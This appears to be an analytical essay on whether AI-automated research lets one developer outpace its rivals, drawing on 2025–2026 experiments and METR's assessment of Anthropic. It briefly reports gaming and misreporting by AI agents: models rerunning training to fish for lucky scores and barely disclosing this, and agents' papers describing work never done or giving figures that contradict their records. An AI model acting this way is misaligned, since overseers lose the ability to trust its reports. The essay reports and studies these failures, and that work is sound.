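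Some evidence from 2026 suggests that researchers with access to the best models already have an advantage. In *The short age of dragon riders*, an essay on AI in research, the physicist Tilloy (2026) notes that internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic have solved many open problems, and takes this as a sign that they are a generation ahead of public models. These companies might therefore be able to make discoveries that someone using public models can't. But at least two companies have such models, so a capability threshold may well leave a few developers competing instead of one with a monopoly. Tilloy also thinks that the best public models lack research taste and are worse than the best researchers at asking good questions and getting out of dead ends. If internal models have the same weakness, automated researchers may not yet have passed the threshold anywhere.

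Thresholds may also be less sharp than the example assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that very advanced AI could give its owner a decisive military and political advantage over someone with today's AI, but not over a competitor whose AI is only slightly worse. Similarly, a rival just below the leader's level might find the new paradigm more slowly instead of having no chance. The ordinary model would then describe the situation better, with the difference in quality counted as a difference in effort.

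### Independent search and a common target

The formula assumes that developers search independently and that extra researchers within one company don't repeat each other's work. Copies of one AI model may well produce similar ideas. Chan and colleagues mention duplicated work as one cause of diminishing returns, and it would lower b for a leader whose advantage consists mostly of more copies. But duplication among rivals helps the leader, so twenty small laboratories are a serious challenge only if they explore different ideas. If four rivals used the same public model, read the same papers and tried the same experiments, they would in the extreme case count as a single searcher with an effort of 1. The leader's chance with b = 1 would then rise from 50% to 80%.

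In the model, everyone is also looking for the same paradigm. In reality there may be several, and a rival that finds a better one a year later may still overtake the leader. Also, only the effort that goes into finding new paradigms counts. If the leader put most of its effort of 4 into refining a profitable method and only a tenth into the search, while four rivals each put half of theirs into the search, the leader's chance of being first with b = 1 would be 17%, lower than any single rival's.

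### How rivals respond

The model keeps each rival's effort fixed, whatever the leader does. Jennifer Reinganum objected to this kind of simplification in early work on research races. She argued that a reasonable model has to let firms change their spending during the race, because a competitor may win at any moment.

Economic models differ on what trailing firms would then do. In some, a firm must complete several stages to win. When progress is certain, the slightest advantage for one firm makes the other drop out at once. When progress is partly random, the follower usually stays in but spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that a follower keeps competing only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. If it can't jump ahead, it drops out even when its chance of winning is almost as good as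 the leader's. In AI, a paradigm shift is the most obvious way to jump ahead. If investors came to believe that the leader would find every future shift, some rivals might lose their funding, which would make the belief partly self-fulfilling.

Doraszelski reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing another assumption. In the standard model, past work has no effect on the current chance of success, so a company that has searched for five years is no closer to a discovery than one that has just started with the same effort. Doraszelski makes the discovery rate depend on a firm's accumulated knowledge as well as its current spending. A firm with a lot of knowledge can then ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. For example, when Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the Project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003.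 Celera had started behind but, by Doraszelski's account, still finished a draft first, in 2000.

This result applies only partly to AI. The firms in Doraszelski's model are identical except for what they know, so the one behind can always choose to work harder. An AI developer that is short of chips may not have that choice. The leader also benefits from having the results of more past experiments, including failures it never published. A paradigm shift may make some of this knowledge worthless, but records of what didn't work and skill at running large experiments would probably keep much of their value.

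### If rivals can copy

The model ends when someone makes the discovery, but in practice ideas spread to competitors. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if companies can't stop well-resourced thieves from stealing their models, competitors may always be able to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries in which the follower advances through its own research and by absorbing a share of the gap between them. The gap can then settle at a constant size. Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, and the follower gains 4 from its own research plus a fifth of the gap. The gap stops growing at 30 points, because the follower then absorbs 6 points a month and also gains 10 in total. If the follower absorbed only a tenth, the gap would stop growing at 60. But if automation kept increasing the leader's monthly gain while the follower's own research stayed the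 same, the gap would keep widening despite the copying.

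## Can automated researchers find new paradigms, or only refine the current one?

The formula for the race counts research effort from both a developer's people and its AI systems. But if AI systems can only refine the current method, a million copies of the leader's best model would help it find the next paradigm mainly by speeding up its human researchers' experiments. Public tests from 2025 and 2026 clearly show that AI can refine existing methods, but they include no clear case of an AI system finding a new paradigm by itself.

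### Search with an automatic score

AI systems have their best record on verifiable tasks, where a computer can score each attempt. A well-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, a program that scores other programs. Language models then propose changes to the code. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores each new version and stores the best working ones in a database, which later rounds build on. It also keeps the stored programs varied, for example in length and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too soon.

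AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation in the code that trains Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. That refinement is valuable at Google's scale, but it only produces the same model slightly sooner. AlphaEvolve can also find things that experts have long missed, such as the first improvement in 56 years to a famous method for multiplying matrices. In both cases, though, people had already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

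Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, applied a similar loop to the design of AI models. Their system begins each round by looking up relevant human research, and ends it by having a language model turn the experiment's long logs into a short report for later rounds. In round t, it draws a new program p_t from a probability distribution

p_t ~ P(p | S_t, R_t)

where S_t is a sample of earlier attempts and their results, and R_t is a small set of notes from the research literature. For the design of new architectures, the store of notes began with about 150 entries from 100 papers. The starting point was DeltaNet, a human design that processes long texts more cheaply than a standard transformer. Over 1,773 rounds the system produced 1,350 designs, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet. The best was 0.97 points better, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements. The system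 also found better ways to clean training data, and reinforcement learning algorithms that beat a widely used one by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics test.

This comes closer to a paradigm shift than saving 1% of training time, since both the transformer and reasoning models came from changes to architectures or training algorithms. But Xu and colleagues chose the family of designs, the baseline and the tests. A gain of about one point also doesn't show whether the advantage grows with computing power, as the transformer's did. The 105 designs look like refinements until someone shows that it does.

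A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison with people. Participants train a small language model (124 million parameters) as efficiently as they can. In one version, they try to reach a fixed prediction error in the fewest training steps, and may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) and some related settings. For *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work on this version for two weeks in spring 2026. After about 10,000 training runs, Claude Code had reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

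The agents could read the methods that human participants were posting during the same weeks, and they built their best results on those methods. The staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline under that rule.

In August Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale and without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models. The models started from 3,290 steps and did not know the methods behind the human record of 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54%. Again, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

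The models mostly proposed the same ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or a crash caused by their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. This is encouraging for automated searches for new paradigms, since a new paradigm may also need several parts that do little on their own.

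Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of novelty came from the contest or from a limit of the models. One reason to suspect the models is that a human participant in an earlier version of the contest invented the Muon optimizer, which the Chinese developer Moonshot later used to train Kimi K2, a far larger model than those in the contest. Models may be getting better at inventing new methods, however. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest with small images, Fable added innovations to a leading solution, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes such as shortening the training schedule.

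### Research without an automatic score

No evaluator can score the choice of a hypothesis, or the decision to abandon a project and start again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with a method called shadow evaluation. An AI agent is given the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper isn't public, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review would be a much noisier test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

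The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about separating and controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was about AI models that make predictions from tables of data, and called for a detector that raises an alarm when new data make such a model less accurate. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for graphics processors, and open web access. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

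The authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, the team's collaborators had put the median chance of at least a "weak accept" at 30%. The agents did better at the engineering than the collaborators had predicted. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, whereas nine of the 11 collaborators who answered had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The human authors were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

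The trouble began when those hypotheses ran into difficulties. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways in which the agents failed:

- They had poor judgement about what good research requires. They rejected their most ambitious hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings.
- They did not solve problems creatively. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
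- They did not go back and start again. The detector agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.
- They managed time and money badly. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their credits unspent.
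- They lost track of their instructions, and both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Giving up early would be especially harmful in a search for new paradigms, where the first version of a good idea may well fail. But a human supervisor could correct this fault. Someone who checked on the detector project on the second day could have told the agent to start again while most of its budget remained. These results therefore count against fully automated discovery much more than against people using AI to test their own ideas faster.

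To check whether the agent software had caused the poor results, the team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex. The new agent found a dataset with real changes over time, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial ones, but it otherwise did little better. Its experiments were too small, it made no novel contribution, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on switching between hypotheses.

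Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The human researchers had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Nature news report, includes an outside criticism that tighter control software around the model might have prevented some of the failures.

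Still, these projects were much easier than finding a paradigm shift, since most good conference papers are refinements. An agent that can't write such a paper is unlikely to find an advance like the transformer unaided, and it might still be far from doing so once it can.

### Tests of newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their evaluation with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Owen and Bye of Epoch AI tested part of the same question in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They compared the results with a technique in which an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

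Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after a correction for slower training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but barely mentioned them in its write-up.

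The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the paper, but neither model fully matched its results. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published technique, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to rebuild it after several bad experiments. Even with the right idea available, a model can fail to make it work, so the common view that AI executes well and lacks only ideas is too simple.

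According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Tests of the public version may therefore understate what Anthropic's own researchers can do with their models.

False claims about results are another obstacle. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, in directions that scientists at US national laboratories had proposed from their own unpublished work. None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The shadow evaluations went better, with the main agent catching all five cases in which subagents misreported results. The agents' honesty matters for the race because a leader that runs ten times as many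 unreliable agents also has ten times as much work to check.

When agents also choose the question, their papers tend to be sound but unambitious. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five such papers, giving average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models all fell below the target on a set of 25 machine learning challenges. The models had to devise their own experiments and measures within 12 hours.

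In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar difference between choosing questions and answering them. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The paper also mentions broader analyses with conflicting results, in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline.

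All of these results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic, one of the leading companies, judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

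### The argument from mathematics

Some people expect these weaknesses to disappear soon, or to matter less than they seem to, because AI improved so quickly at mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field. Patel describes this progress in a November 2026 essay and calls mathematics a preview of what will happen to AI research.

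In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematicians' papers had been solved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record was four in a year, so the recent pace is about 16 times as fast. Good mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of these problems, so it is hard to argue that AI can only do routine work.

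Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that mathematics is more than proof. In a passage Patel quotes, Ord grants that AI systems are starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of enquiry. Djbinder's count can't be used to test this objection, because it includes only problems that people had already posed and widely discussed. It is evidence against a narrower doubt, which Patel accepts, that AI is mainly good at tasks like finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

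Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, and that AI research depends on such questions even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so a new concept can be worth more to them than answers to many particular problems. AI companies mainly want cheaper training and smarter models. They will use a method that works before anyone can explain it, and deep learning has needed little new theory over the past 15 years. Patel concludes that persistence and wide knowledge, applied to many well-defined problems, would be worth far more in AI research than in mathematics.

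This is a good answer to Ord on theory, because an AI system could find a new paradigm without understanding why it works. But somebody still has to choose which problem to work on, and a breakthrough may depend on that choice. The researchers who trained language models to reason had to decide that longer reasoning was worth pursuing before they had a score to improve.

The comparison with mathematics also breaks down because results in AI research are harder to check. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language with little compute and near certainty. A test of a new training method may take days on expensive chips, and its result is noisy and may not hold at larger scale. An automated mathematician can therefore discard thousands of failed attempts using little compute, while an automated AI researcher has to run experiments for each one. If the argument from mathematics is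 right, automated research would therefore give developers with a lot of computing power an advantage over everyone else.

### Could a search have found the transformer sooner?

Patel's main example from AI is Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If paradigm shifts are mostly new combinations of known parts, a system that has read every paper and never gets tired should be good at finding them.

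The dates support only part of this. The transformer appeared in June 2017, and attention was already known two years earlier. But the transformer also uses residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size. Researchers published the first in December 2015 and the second in July 2016. A team in mid-2015 would have had to invent both or use the cruder alternatives of the time. All the main parts were public for only about 11 months before somebody combined them.

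A rough calculation shows how long a search without hindsight might have taken. If a researcher in 2016 knew of 20 promising techniques, and the right design used five of them, there would have been 15,504 combinations to try. The smaller of the two main transformer models took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs, so a company with a hundred eight-GPU machines could have tried every combination in about 11 weeks. But each combination can be put together and tuned in many ways. With just ten versions of each, the search would have taken about two years, as long as the head start Douglas has in mind, unless the researcher had the judgement to leave out some techniques from the start.

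A fairer test would give an AI system only what researchers knew before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Owen and Bye did this for a much smaller advance, and the best model achieved 15% of the gain. Their result, the best available check on Douglas's argument, suggests that current models are still poor at finding even modest new methods when they have not seen the answer. However, the evidence is limited because it covers only one technique and two models.

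### When a new method looks worse

An automated search needs a score, and a new paradigm may do badly on existing scores at first. Gundlach and colleagues raised this possibility for methods that work better only at large scale. For example, suppose a new method is exactly as good as the old one at 10^20 operations, and its compute-equivalent gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in computing power. At C operations the gain is

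f(C) = 1.5^(log₁₀ C − 20)

| Operations per training run | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.44 times |
| 10^19 | 0.67 times |
| 10^20 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 2.3 times |
| 10^25 | 7.6 times |

A loop that tests ideas at 10^18 operations and keeps only improvements would discard this method, even though using it in a very large training run would help as much as having 7.6 times the computing power. The developer could instead test each idea at both 10^18 and 10^19 operations and keep those whose gain rises with scale. This would keep the method but use 11 times as much compute per idea, which is again easier for a developer with plenty of experiment compute.

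It is unclear how often this problem occurs in practice. For many years before 2012, neural networks did worse than other methods on most tests, so a search guided by test scores would have dropped them. The transformer beat older designs even in small experiments, and the Toronto network of 2012 won its contest outright, but both were already mature versions of their approaches.

A second version of the problem arises when the score assumes the current method. Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel calls this measure extremely verifiable, which it is, but researchers can't use it to rank a system that learns without predicting text. In response to objections to the essay, Patel proposes measures that do not depend on any paradigm, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical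 problems it can solve. A more demanding measure is how soon a system that has read only pre-1700 texts could work out general relativity.

These tests would be fairer to a new paradigm, but only once it works well. An early version would probably score zero on the tests in mathematics and physics, and a researcher couldn't tell from a zero whether the idea is promising. The video game test seems better, because even a weak system can improve a little faster than its predecessor. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, argues that turning a vague goal into a measure that nobody can cheat is most of the work of building advanced AI. The repeated training runs in Owen and Bye's test support this concern, since two strong models exploited the noise in a fairly simple score.

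Patel also replies that real advances in AI tend to be general, so they should show up on many measures at once. Testing on many measures is a reasonable defence against cheating, because luck or a trick on one test won't usually carry over to ten others. It helps less in the early stage of a paradigm, when a method may not yet do well on any of them.

### Do automated researchers all look in the same places?

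A search can score well yet miss a new paradigm because it stays close to familiar ideas. Hao, Xu and colleagues reported signs of a similar narrowing among human scientists in a 2026 *Nature* study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Across about 41 million natural science papers, researchers who used AI published roughly three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI adoption was associated with a fall of almost 5% in the range of topics scientists collectively studied. A likely reason is that AI tools help most where data is already plentiful, which draws researchers towards established problems.

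This is only indirect evidence about automated AI research. The study is about scientists who chose to use AI as a tool, often specialised software from before the era of language models. Those who adopt AI may differ from other scientists in ways that also affect their choice of topics. Scientists gain citations and advance their careers by working on popular problems, but an AI company could instruct a thousand agents to each pursue a different direction.

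Automated researchers may not pursue a wide range of ideas. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, models from many different companies converged on much the same ideas even without access to each other's work. They had presumably learned from many of the same papers. The contest was narrow, and a wider question might produce more variety. Prime Intellect also found that models became slightly more creative when they could not search the literature, which suggests that easy access to existing methods can discourage new ones.

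If automated researchers tend to explore the same directions, every developer that relies on them will neglect the same alternatives. A small group with an unpopular idea could then find something that the leader's agents had overlooked. Neural networks were one such idea before 2012.

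## How good is the leader's research automation, and who else can use it?

Outside researchers usually test the models that companies sell, while the companies' own staff may already be using better ones. METR got a closer look at Anthropic from August to October 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is the best evidence so far of how fast a leading developer is progressing, although only part of what supports it is public.

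### About twice the earlier speed

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

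The part of the evidence that anyone can examine is a benchmark index. A single test is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting many tests on one scale. It assigns each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and in its basic form it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

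where a describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get half marks. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives an estimate of every C and D, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores mean anything.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes scores for models it never released. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Since October 2025, the scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

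The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so METR's conclusion of roughly two also depends on other evidence, much of it confidential.

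Some people suspected that the faster trend was a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored far above earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, found that the yearly rise in Anthropic's index had gone from 15.5 points to 28.8. It also suggested that Mythos Preview might just be a larger model, in which case progress would slow again once training compute returned to its usual trend. METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that the public models alone could still be read as showing one step up and no lasting change, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out.

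### How much of it comes from AI?

METR roughly guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

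The second account matters for paradigm shifts because it describes people testing more of their own ideas. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early "signs of life".

If AI nearly doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by more than a factor of two, because their work is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose better algorithms supplied a share s of the old rate of progress and growing training compute supplied the rest. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor x, where

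s × x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on automation inside the leading companies, puts s at perhaps 60% or 80%, which gives an x of 2.7 or 2.25. Cotra uses 2 to 3 for x. Finding better algorithms takes experiment compute as well as labour. If the two are equally important and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by x², or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5 times for the same doubling of progress.

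In informal emoji polls in the company chat in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this closely matches the estimate of 10. But both numbers are rough, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and mentioned its own research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

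Earlier estimates were lower. In March 2026, the median researcher among 130 at Anthropic estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee work four times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code produced instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions, one of which is that the new code is as good as the old.

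A gain of several times in researchers' speed therefore looks plausible, but nobody has measured it directly.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

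The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful for judging whether Anthropic is finding new paradigms, because a gain that grew with computing power, as the transformer's did, would suggest a new method. Without these estimates, outsiders can see that Anthropic's models improved quickly but not what kind of discovery improved them.

METR disclosed other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

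Still, a sceptical outsider with access learned details that Anthropic had left vague in public. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

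If Anthropic is right that the details it withheld would help its competitors, it knows useful things about automated research that they do not. Such secrecy may also slow the spread of a new paradigm.

### What the developers measure themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on their own automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

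OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, valued at the prices an outside customer would pay.

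The companies' figures don't show that OpenAI is three times as automated as it would be without agents, or more automated than Anthropic. An agent can run for eight hours and achieve nothing, or finish a person's full day of work in minutes. A researcher who directs three agents all day would add three agent-workdays to OpenAI's figure, but would add little to Anthropic's if the researcher is leading the work. The two companies also count different people, with OpenAI's "researchers" including managers and staff who build infrastructure. OpenAI's figures also leave out some of the agents' use.

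Success rates are more informative than running time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's figures for November, reports that agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. Earlier in the year, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that the pace of progress probably won't keep up with measures of activity, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

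Two of Anthropic's tests show how much its models' ability varies with the kind of work. In one, the company asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Automated search does best on verifiable tasks like this one.

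The other test measured judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the two choices. It preferred the model's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice could be improved on, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. But the improvement between models suggests that AI may learn to choose research directions and not only follow them, even though it still often fails at open-ended research.

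### Is the leader pulling away?

A company that doubles its speed doesn't gain on its rivals if they double theirs too. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

If the difference were real and lasted, the gap would soon be obvious. Suppose Anthropic makes two years of progress, measured at the pre-automation pace, each year, while a typical rival makes 1.4. After one year Anthropic would be 0.6 years further ahead, and the rival would need about five months to make that up at its new speed.

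Part of the difference probably comes from Anthropic's starting point. The table shows some of the highest scores on Epoch AI's public index since the first reasoning models. The first four each set a record.

| Date | Model | Developer | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 |
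| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 154.0 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic and OpenAI | The two highest |

A company that was behind the record in 2025 and shares the top of the index in 2026 must have improved faster than the record did. This means the company caught up, but it doesn't show whether it will pull ahead of the others. METR also mentions that relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger.

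The gaps between the top companies were small when one took the record from another. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.0-point lead over o1 was less than two months of progress. Google then held the record for 16 days, until o3 beat it by 2.4 points, or about two months of progress. Both gaps are within the margin of error, since the 90% confidence intervals of the successive record-holders overlap.

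By November 2026 the leading pair had changed, but two companies were still at the top. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company with its own index, also ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second that month, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Public rankings therefore show a change of leader but little sign of one company pulling far ahead of the rest.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they lag by four months. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of about 5 points, or more than 9 if the rate of progress at the top has doubled.

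### Models that nobody outside can use

Public rankings can include only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies use some of their models before releasing them. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview at the time of the staff poll in March, a month before it announced the model. OpenAI was running experiments on models of the GPT-6 Astra class by 20 July, and Astra's public rollout began a few days before 6 September, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that OpenAI researchers' use of agents rose sharply in late July because they had internal access to Astra.

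These head starts last roughly a month to six weeks. Six weeks of progress at 14 points a year is 1.6 points, and at twice that pace it is 3.2. That is more than the gap between OpenAI and Google when they exchanged the record in 2025, so the company at the top of a public ranking may be behind a competitor with a better model in testing. Other companies have internal models too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which METR had access to the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

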